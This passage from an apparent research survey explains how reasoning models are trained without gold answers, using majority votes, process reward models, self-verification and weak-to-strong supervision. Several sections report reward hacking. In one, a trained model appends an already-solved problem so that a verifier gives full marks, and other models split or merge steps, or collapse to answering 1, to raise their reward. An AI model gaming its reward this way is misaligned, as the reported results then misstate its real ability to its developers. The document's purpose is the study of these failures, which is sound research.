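| Problems in the batch | R with unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | R with aligned errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors largely cancel, while the gold contributions share a direction and add up. Errors that share a direction also add up, so R levels off at 0.3 as batches grow instead of falling to zero.

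At the start of training, majority votes for Qwen3-4B-Base had an error coherence of at most 0.0004, about the same as random rewards. The gold contributions had a coherence of 0.022 on problems where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The majority vote was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch, but the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. When they repeated the comparison on five Qwen and Llama models and corrected for noise from the choice of problems, the updates from votes and from gold answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

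The same reasoning explains why, when the team flipped gold grades, random flips did much less harm than flips by a common rule. The rule marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The last column gives the corrected cosine between each update and the gold update, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones:

| Reward | Share of grades that differ from gold | Cosine with the gold update |
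|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, but these are estimates, and the one for 30% random flips was too noisy for the team to give an interval. Theory supports that estimate, though. If a program flips each grade independently with probability ε, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its length. With 30% flipped, the model should move in the right direction at 40% of the usual speed. The length rule does much more harm because it teaches the model on every problem that short answers are better.

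Self-certainty has a similar weakness, since it favours confident writing regardless of the problem. Its cosine was 0.90 on the small Qwen model in the table. On two Llama models it was between 0.76 and 0.79, even after the researchers controlled for length. This may help explain why Jin and colleagues saw confidence rewards shorten a model's reasoning.

A model can therefore make real improvements while training on wrong labels, even on problems where its majority answer starts out wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority-vote labels for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, nearly all of them absent from its training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 (20%), compared with about 7% expected from resampling alone.

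### How far the two accounts fit together

Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, no other problems could offset a wrong label, so the model could only become surer of its answer. Wilson and colleagues used 256 different problems in every step and stopped after 26 steps, less than a quarter of one pass through their 29,000 problems. Their model therefore had almost no opportunity to strengthen the same wrong answer repeatedly, which is the process the theorem describes.

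Even in those short runs, training on voted labels mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by a vote. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 23.7 points with voted labels, nearly as much as the 26.2 points with gold answers. But maj@64, the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts, rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels, compared with 84.5% with gold answers.

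This gap is hard for the batch account to explain, because updates that point in the same direction should lead to similar models. Larger batches should help if the remaining errors cancel, but doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap. The researchers also trained only two models with each reward, and at step 10 the runs differed enough to make the advantage of gold answers uncertain.

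The 92 problems in the first batch whose attempts were all right or all wrong may be part of the explanation. Gold answers have no effect on these problems, but when every attempt is wrong, a vote may still reward a wrong answer. The main comparison leaves these problems out. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update, although the corrected cosine stayed close to 1.

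Small errors could also build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. They accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the gold signal. At those rates, the errors would never overtake the gold signal. The batch account can therefore explain collapse only if wrong labels become more coherent later in training. Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop too early to show whether they do, though the model's outputs started becoming much more random after step 15.

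The effect of dataset size is harder to explain with either account. He et al. ran 600 steps of training on datasets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended with rising reward and falling accuracy. In one test, they deliberately chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

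One suggested reason is that a model can memorize a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model trained on 32 problems drifted only about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512. Another possible reason is that a problem stops affecting the model once all the model's attempts at it agree. With only 32 problems, this happens quickly, and the votes then have little further influence, right or wrong.

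"Stable" here means that accuracy on other benchmarks holds up, not that the model learns to solve its training problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tested models on the problems they had trained on. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a small Qwen model's attempts came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop is small, but the votes had clearly made the model more certain of wrong answers. Using a small dataset may limit the damage on other benchmarks, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate.

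### One answer to everything

Ye and colleagues recorded a collapse while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH training problems, using a vote among the model's eight attempts at each problem as the label. In the last 50 steps, the model came to answer 1 to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, where the maximum is 2 (one point for agreement and one for a readable answer). Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about what it would get by always answering 1, since the gold answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the problems.

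The model's reasoning could stay sound after its final answer had gone wrong. In one problem, it had to find the sum of the x-values where the graph of y = (5x² − 9)/(3x² + 5x + 2) has vertical asymptotes. It set the denominator to zero, found x = −2/3 and x = −1, and correctly added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how the final answer is chosen. The score of answer k on problem x is

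ℓ_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) represents the model's internal state after reading and working on the problem. The parameters w_k and b_k are the same for all problems. If 1 wins the vote on some problems, training raises b_1, which makes 1 more likely on every other problem as well. It then wins more votes, and b_1 rises again. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, these errors are highly coherent, because they all push the model towards the same answer. They also violate the theorem's first assumption, since 1 replaces whatever answer used to have the majority.

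Once all eight attempts give the answer 1, the votes no longer change the model. If one attempt gives the correct answer, training suppresses that answer. The drift penalty does little to prevent this because it adds up over tokens, so changing the final answer, which is only a few tokens long, adds a much smaller penalty than changing the reasoning. Ye and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the probabilities of the answer tokens moved away from the original model's much faster than those of the reasoning tokens.

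Their proof shows that a nearly collapsed model tends to collapse completely. It doesn't show that every run will nearly collapse, and it treats each answer as a single choice with its own adjustable score. Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run to its collapse, and Ye and colleagues did not measure error coherence, so the link between their accounts is plausible but untested.

The same thing can happen without votes. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a model on open-ended writing tasks and rewarded low uncertainty in the part of its output marked as the answer. For nearly every task, the model learned to write three dots.

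### What the remedies change

All of these failures occur because the model can raise its reward by agreeing with itself more, or by becoming more confident, without being right more often. None of the proposed remedies removes this cause, but some make it much harder for the model to raise its reward in these ways.

The simplest remedy is to take more votes. This reduces the chance that an unlucky sample produces a majority for something other than the model's most probable answer, but it doesn't help if that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* quantifies this limit. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 30% of the time, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2m · 0.2²) that the vote is wrong, where m is the number of attempts. That is at least 92% with 32 attempts and 99.4% with 64.

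**Abstaining on weak votes.** GRPO gives weak majorities too much influence, because each matching attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts match. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the attempts and is more than 12.5 percentage points ahead of the next one. It also penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the attempts, but only if the model was more uncertain than average while writing them. The uncertainty condition is meant to spare rare but correct answers.

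With 32 attempts per vote, SCRL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks to 49.3%, against 41.6% for TTRL. Most of that lead came from Minerva, where TTRL broke down during training. Without Minerva, SCRL averaged 51.2% and TTRL 48.4%. SCRL led by 10 points on the harder AIME 2025, which fits the idea that SCRL helps most when votes are scattered.

But a wrong answer still passes if enough attempts agree on it. In the earlier example with eight attempts, the wrong answer, 12, had 50% of the attempts and a lead of 25 percentage points, so SCRL would reward it. SCRL would also accept 7 as the answer to the fraction problem, because nine of the sixteen attempts gave it. A model that always answers 1 would meet both conditions every time.

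**Penalizing unreliable attempts.** RESTRAIN, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives weight to several candidate answers instead of choosing one. According to *What If Consensus Lies?*, it also penalizes attempts that are overconfident or inconsistent with the others. In results that Wilson and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 38.0% to 51.0% on six benchmarks, almost matching the 51.4% from training with gold answers. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, it achieved about 80% of the gain from gold answers. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family rose from 19.2% to 35.8%, compared with 39.6% with gold answers.

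Softer labels should slow the feedback, because an answer that leads early no longer receives the whole reward. However, the method still judges reliability from the model's own outputs, which give little reason to penalize a mistake the model makes consistently and with ordinary confidence.

OM-GRPO, Ye and colleagues' own method, still scores each attempt by agreement, but it doesn't train the model on the tokens of the final answer. The model therefore can't raise its reward by directly learning to write 1, and has to change the reasoning that comes before the answer. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a score based on the share of attempts that gave the same answer. To estimate these shares better, it shows the model pairs of its own solutions, asks for a short final answer for each pair, and adds those answers to the count.

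Of the remedies here, this one has the most direct evidence that it prevents collapse. OM-GRPO stayed stable for ten passes through the training data. When Ye and colleagues removed only the mask, the collapse came back. They also trained on the answer tokens at reduced strength. Training remained stable at a quarter of the normal strength, but accuracy declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. These results strongly suggest that the answer tokens were the main route to collapse in this setting.

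Average scores on nine benchmarks were also close to those from gold answers:

| Model | Gold answers | Majority vote | OM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.6% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.5% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 41.4% | 43.3% |

The comparison is biased in voting's favor, because for methods that collapsed, the team reported the saved copy of the model that scored best on a validation set with gold answers.

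Masking doesn't correct the labels, though. In the fraction problem, attempts with the algebra slip would still get the highest reward, and training would reinforce the slip because it is part of the reasoning. Masking prevents the model from separating its answer from its working, but it can't help when most attempts make the same mistake in the working.

**Rewarding novelty.** EVOL-RL (Zhou et al., 2025) keeps the majority vote but also rewards attempts that differ from the others. This counters the loss of variety that leaves a model with one answer and no training signal. Even if all attempts gave the same answer, some would be more novel than others, so their rewards would still differ. More variety also gives the model more chances to find a correct answer. But the vote still decides which answer counts as right, so a novel route to a wrong majority answer can receive a higher reward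 than a familiar route to the same answer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* argues that a wrong but decisive majority generally can't be identified without outside information, because it looks just like a right one. The paper's method addresses only errors that come from sampling. It makes smaller updates when the vote is close and stores solutions from problems on which all attempts agreed, so the model can relearn them if a later vote contradicts them. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. On AIME 2025, where the models started with almost no correct answers, training still collapsed for two of the five models.

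## Can models label reasoning by checking it?

In the fraction problem, a majority vote would reward the wrong answer, 7, but a model that checks the answer can reject it. If the numerator is 7, the denominator is 3 × 7 − 7 = 14, and 7/14 is not 2/5. The check takes one line, needs no answer key, and gives the same result however many attempts agree on 7.

Whether checks like this can replace gold answers depends on how much better models are at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. It also depends on how the models learned to find mistakes, because a verifier may itself have been trained on gold answers.

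### When checking is easier than solving

Solving a hard sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has only one correct answer, finding it is harder than checking it, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. When a question has many correct answers, checking one can be harder than finding one. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to tell whether two arbitrary large networks have the same structure.

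Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the advantage for 37 models on nine benchmarks. If a solver keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy approaches the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They therefore define

verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy

Gains from checking were larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions of fact, where a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from using a verifier from a different model family. Verifiers were more likely to accept wrong answers from solvers whose answers were more similar to their own.

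Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models also have less to gain from checking a finished answer because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. This complicates an earlier finding in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that small models gained nothing from checking themselves and that the relative gain grew with pretraining compute.

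A better solver also makes mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

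This difference can remove most of the benefit of checking. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, then 82% of the solutions it accepts are correct, which is 22 points above the solver's own accuracy. If it rejects 17%, the gain is only 3 points.

Verifiers also reject correct solutions, and do so more often on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own answer.

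*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives more encouraging results for very hard, open-ended mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and human annotators judged the same steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, so these models could find at least some of their own mistakes.

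### Voting on the checks

ScalePRM, the method that Rahman and colleagues used to train reward models without gold answers, works like this:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight attempts at each of 8,000 mathematics problems.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each attempt 16 times without seeing the gold answer. Each time, it explains its reasoning and marks every step correct or incorrect.
3. A program takes a majority vote on each step.
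4. The program picks at random one of the 16 written checks whose marks all match the majority.
5. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these checks, which turns it into a process reward model (PRM).

If 11 of the 16 checks reject the line 5x = 6x − 7, the line is labeled incorrect, even if every attempt at the problem contains it.

Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM that gives only its marks and another that also writes out its reasons. They compared several ways of making the labels by measuring F1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step:

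| Source of the step labels | Marks only | Marks with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then a critique and revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Checking with the gold answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on every step did slightly better than using the gold answer in all four parts of ProcessBench, for both kinds of PRM. For the PRM that gives only marks, the gold answer added 2.5 points to a single check and voting added 3.6. This suggests that extra checking can make up for a missing answer key, but the key may still help when used with voting, since Rahman and colleagues didn't combine the two. The Qwen team's released PRM, which used gold answers to filter its labels, scored 73.5 with half as many parameters, although its training data were different.

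The labels may have been good only because the verifier was larger than the model being trained. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the verifier, so that one model wrote the attempts, checked them and learned from the checks. The resulting PRM scored 65.1, compared with 61.8 for one trained on single checks. The score of 65.1 is 1.3 points below that of the PRM trained on the larger verifier's labels with gold answers.

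The team also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, and single checks agreed on 76%. If every check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a vote among 16 would be right about 99% of the time. That the voted labels reached only 89% suggests that the verifier misjudges some steps in the same way nearly every time, which more votes can't correct. Some of the disagreements may also be the researchers' own mistakes.

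### How a gold answer can spoil step labels

Rahman and colleagues attribute the weaker result with gold answers to a kind of anchoring, in which a verifier given the answer puts too much weight on whether the attempt reached it. Suppose an attempt at the fraction problem contains the incorrect equation 5x = 6x − 7 and then reaches 14 through a second error. A verifier given 14 as the correct answer may accept both errors. If another attempt sets up the equation correctly but ends in 7, the verifier may reject the correct opening line along with the faulty one.

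Monte Carlo labels have a related weakness, since they also judge a step by the answer it leads to. But the gold answer can also help. The experts who annotated ProcessBench hesitated over hard problems until they had reference answers. A verifier that judged the steps before seeing the answer might get this help while avoiding the bias.

### Rewards from the trained verifier

The researchers then used their PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first taught it a fixed format with 113,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if its format was valid and the PRM's final verdict was positive, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was:

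| Reward | One attempt per problem | Average of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Gold answer | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM, marks only | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM, marks with reasons | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The 16-attempt average is more reliable because each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems and one lucky answer moves its score by 3.3 points. On that measure, only the PRM that writes out its reasons beat gold answers. That PRM scored 65.7 at finding errors on ProcessBench, yet its reward was more useful than that of the PRM that scored 67.5.

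The advantage over gold answers may come partly from the PRM's size. The PRM has twice as many parameters as the model it trained, and it learned from checks by an even larger model. Training with gold answers used neither model. A closer comparison would take the reward from the same kind of PRM, trained on labels made with gold answers.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a more direct reward, a majority vote on the final answers of the 16 attempts. At first it worked about as well as gold answers, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the model learned to give identical wrong answers. Training with self-certainty, the confidence reward, collapsed at about the same point. The PRM scores each attempt separately and doesn't change during training, so 16 identical wrong answers can all score 0. But a fixed verifier's weaknesses don't change either, and the model had thousands of chances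 to find them.

### How the model fooled the verifier

One weakness of the PRM was that it did not reliably check whether an output answered the assigned problem. The model learned to follow a failed attempt with a different problem that it had already solved, and the PRM gave the whole output full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 and AIME fell almost to zero. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same behavior when they used a frozen copy of the model to compute a self-certainty reward. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it.

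Rewarding individual steps caused more problems. In one version, the reward was

r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k of the n steps are correct according to the PRM, and y is 1 if the final verdict is positive and 0 otherwise. An attempt with one bad step out of five gets 0.32 from the first term. If the model splits the sound steps until there are twenty in total, it gets 0.38 for the same mathematics. The model duly began to spell out simple additions as several calculations. One solution took 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later on.

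Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led the model to merge its whole solution into one step. A step marked correct earned the full reward in a one-step solution but only a tenth of it in a ten-step solution.

Step rewards did help in one version, which updated the model on a step only when the step's mark agreed with the verdict on the whole attempt. The model trained this way averaged 44.0% on MATH500 and the two AIME benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when trained on the final verdict alone. But the method needed a penalty to keep the number of steps from growing, because the PRM missed more errors in long solutions.

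### From expert grading to automatic labels for proofs

Proofs are a harder test because they often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and grade proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They did not use a formal proof checker, which would require every step to be written in a programming language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of those proofs. Complete, rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor gaps 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs 0.

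The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − expert score|. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which an untrained verifier rightly rejected a solution that gave 54 for a counting problem whose correct answer was 48. But in its explanation, the verifier recalculated the answer as 54 and concluded that the solution was correct.

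The mathematicians therefore also scored a set of the verifier's written analyses. The team used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults reported in an analysis are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores.

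Next, the team trained a proof writer with the verifier's score as the reward. The writer also had to grade its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If a flawed proof deserves 0, the writer can still earn 0.24 by scoring it 0 and accurately explaining why, but it earns nothing if it rates the proof perfect. Before this training, the writer tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

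As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. At first, experts produced these with the help of several machine-written analyses per proof. The team then automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m checks of whether the fault is real. A majority must confirm it.
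3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Repeated analysis helps when the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 64 does is 99.9%. If the verifier can't recognize the flaw, every analysis misses it and the proof gets a 1.

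In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced expert labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. But the verifier had been trained on proof scores and analysis scores from experts, so the procedure was applying their standards to new proofs. Mathematicians also graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

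### One model as solver and verifier

He and colleagues tested whether a model could train on its own checks without any expert examples. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model proposed an expression, then judged it right or wrong in response to a second prompt. That judgment was the reward.

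Trained on 4,000 puzzles, two small Qwen3 base models did much better with this method than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the solver learned to exploit the checks. Their accuracy later recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and it worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version worked with only one.

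He and colleagues see this as evidence that rewards based on checking can keep working as models improve, because a checking procedure doesn't get worse when the solver gets better. That is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but the dip at step 200 shows that a model's checks can get worse. A short program could also have checked every Countdown answer perfectly, so the puzzle is convenient for testing self-checking but doesn't require it.

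Other researchers train the solver and verifier together, which often still requires reference answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) and *ReSI-Math* (2026), the verifier is rewarded for predicting whether an attempt matches a reference answer. *V1* (2026) does the same for programs with test cases, and describes a verifier that learned to give every solution a safe score of about 0.5. The remedy was to reward only scores within 0.2 of the correct score.

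*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gold answers with majority votes. A single model, acting as both solver and verifier, attempts each problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The model then checks up to eight of the attempts that gave this answer. If at least half of the checks end in rejection, training skips the problem. Otherwise, the model trains as a solver on the majority answer. It also trains as a verifier to accept attempts that gave the majority answer and to reject one that gave the least common answer, and it practises revising attempts that it has rejected.

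A verifier trained on votes can learn to overrule a vote if most votes are right and the signs of bad reasoning carry over between problems. For example, a verifier that has learned from other problems to reject badly expanded brackets could reject 7 in the fraction problem, even though 7 got nine votes. But if the model expanded brackets wrongly on nearly every problem, the verifier would learn from the votes to accept the error.

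Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH questions and compared the results with TTRL, which uses votes alone. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

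For the smallest model, the share of wrong majority answers that the verifier filtered out rose during training from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the correct ones. About half of the wrong majority answers still got through. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with gold answers, so it shows an improvement over voting but not how much of the gap to gold-answer training remains.

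The verifier needed equal numbers of training examples to accept and to reject. In a related method without this balance, the verifier learned to reject everything, and the solver's accuracy also collapsed. When the team removed the verifier's written reasoning, leaving only a verdict, its checks became much less accurate.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, check answers only where they expect checking to help. They found that a verifier chose better labels than a majority vote when the attempts were widely split, by more than 5 points at best, but had no advantage when nearly all the attempts agreed. Their method therefore accepts the majority answer as the label when the majority is strong, and trains the verifier on those labels. The verifier then chooses the labels for problems with weak majorities. Accuracy was on average 9.8 points higher than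 with TTRL, and on some benchmarks up to 5 points higher than with gold answers. However, the method accepts a wrong answer if enough attempts agree on it, and that is where an independent check would be most valuable.

*RemoteZero* (2026) applies self-checking to finding places in satellite and aerial images. A separate verifier scores the model's choices in the first round, and after that a frozen copy of the previous round's model scores them. Whatever the verifier learned from people can still influence every later round.

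### Gold answers inside the verifier

ScalePRM has a similar dependence. Its verifier, Qwen3-32B, belongs to a series that Alibaba trained with RLVR on a large scale, as He and colleagues note. So although Rahman and colleagues used no gold answers in their own labelling, the verifier may owe much of its skill at judging mathematics to gold answers for other problems. Their test with a smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, doesn't settle the matter, because that model's family also had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The test shows only that the verifier didn't need to be larger than the model it helped train.

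The problems also depended on human work. They came from Skywork-OR1, a curated collection with answers, which the researchers used for their comparisons. Someone had already selected questions that were clear and solvable. Unselected questions would include ambiguous and impossible ones, for which there may be no sound attempt for the verifier to accept. Every test was also in mathematics, where checking is unusually easy and the verifier had probably been trained the most.

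CoVerRL and the Countdown experiment come closer to independence from human answers, since some of their models were base models that hadn't been through this later training. But base models also learn from text full of worked solutions. Nobody can remove all of those solutions and still have a useful model, so it would be hard to support a claim that any current language model was trained entirely without human answers.

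Researchers could test a narrower claim, that a method needs no verified answers after pretraining. They would have to start both the solver and the verifier from base models, with no fine-tuning on solutions filtered for correctness. They would also have to choose the problems, settings, format rules and stopping point without consulting verified answers. ScalePRM's rule against appended problems wouldn't meet this condition if its researchers added it after seeing test scores fall. Once training was finished, the researchers could use a hidden set of verified answers once to measure the result.

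It would also help to compare ScalePRM's labels from two verifiers with the same pretraining, only one of which has had RLVR. If the labels were equally good, the gold answers used in RLVR would matter little. If the labels from the verifier without RLVR were much worse, ScalePRM would mainly be a way to reuse old gold answers on new problems. That would still be valuable, and *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) does it explicitly, by training a small verifier on a few answered problems and using its most confident judgments to label many others. But reusing answers this way might not work in a subject where nobody had supplied any.

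## Can weaker supervisors or easier problems supply the labels for hard ones?

If gold answers can train a verifier to label new problems, they might also help with problems that are too hard for people to label. Researchers have tried two approaches. In the first, a weaker model labels the hard problems, making some mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. If the stronger model ends up better than its supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. In the second, people label only the problems they can judge reliably, and a model is trained on those. If it then does better on harder problems, the result is called *easy-to-hard generalization*.

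### A small model in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly at the time, so they used a small model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Use it to label examples that it hasn't seen.
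3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0%.

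The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
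| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling (predict which chatbot reply people preferred) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that favours the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, so Burns and colleagues had each model label data for a slightly larger one. This helped in chess, helped only a little on the language tasks, and didn't help in reward modelling. No method worked in all three settings,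 and results were worst in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task to apply that knowledge to. Suppose a weak supervisor marks solutions as right or wrong, and its mistakes follow no pattern. For a student that can follow algebra, correctness is the simplest rule that fits most labels. After training, it may reject 7 as the answer to the fraction problem even if the supervisor accepted it. But if the supervisor accepts every badly expanded bracket, the rule "correct, apart from the brackets" fits the labels better, and a student with enough examples can learn that instead.

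The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes and avoided others. Larger students agreed with the mistakes less often than smaller students did, although the training rewarded them for agreeing. Still, students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of examples and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must be copying its mistakes on at least 15% of examples.

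When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, using gold labels to stop training when accuracy peaked gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because a developer without gold labels couldn't do it.

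Training on the weak labels also made correct answers easier to extract from the student's internal activations. A simple classifier trained on gold labels to read these activations was 72% accurate on average before the student's training and 78% afterwards. Training the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. The activations therefore contained information that the student's own answers didn't fully express, although the researchers still needed gold labels to extract it.

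### Labelling only the easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used reliable labels on easy problems instead of a weak supervisor's unreliable labels on hard ones. They divided the MATH problems by difficulty, keeping the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained evaluators, mainly process reward models, on the easy problems and used them to score attempts at the hard ones. They expected skill at judging solutions to carry over to hard problems better than skill at writing solutions.

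The main reinforcement learning results, for a 7-billion-parameter model called Llemma, were:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
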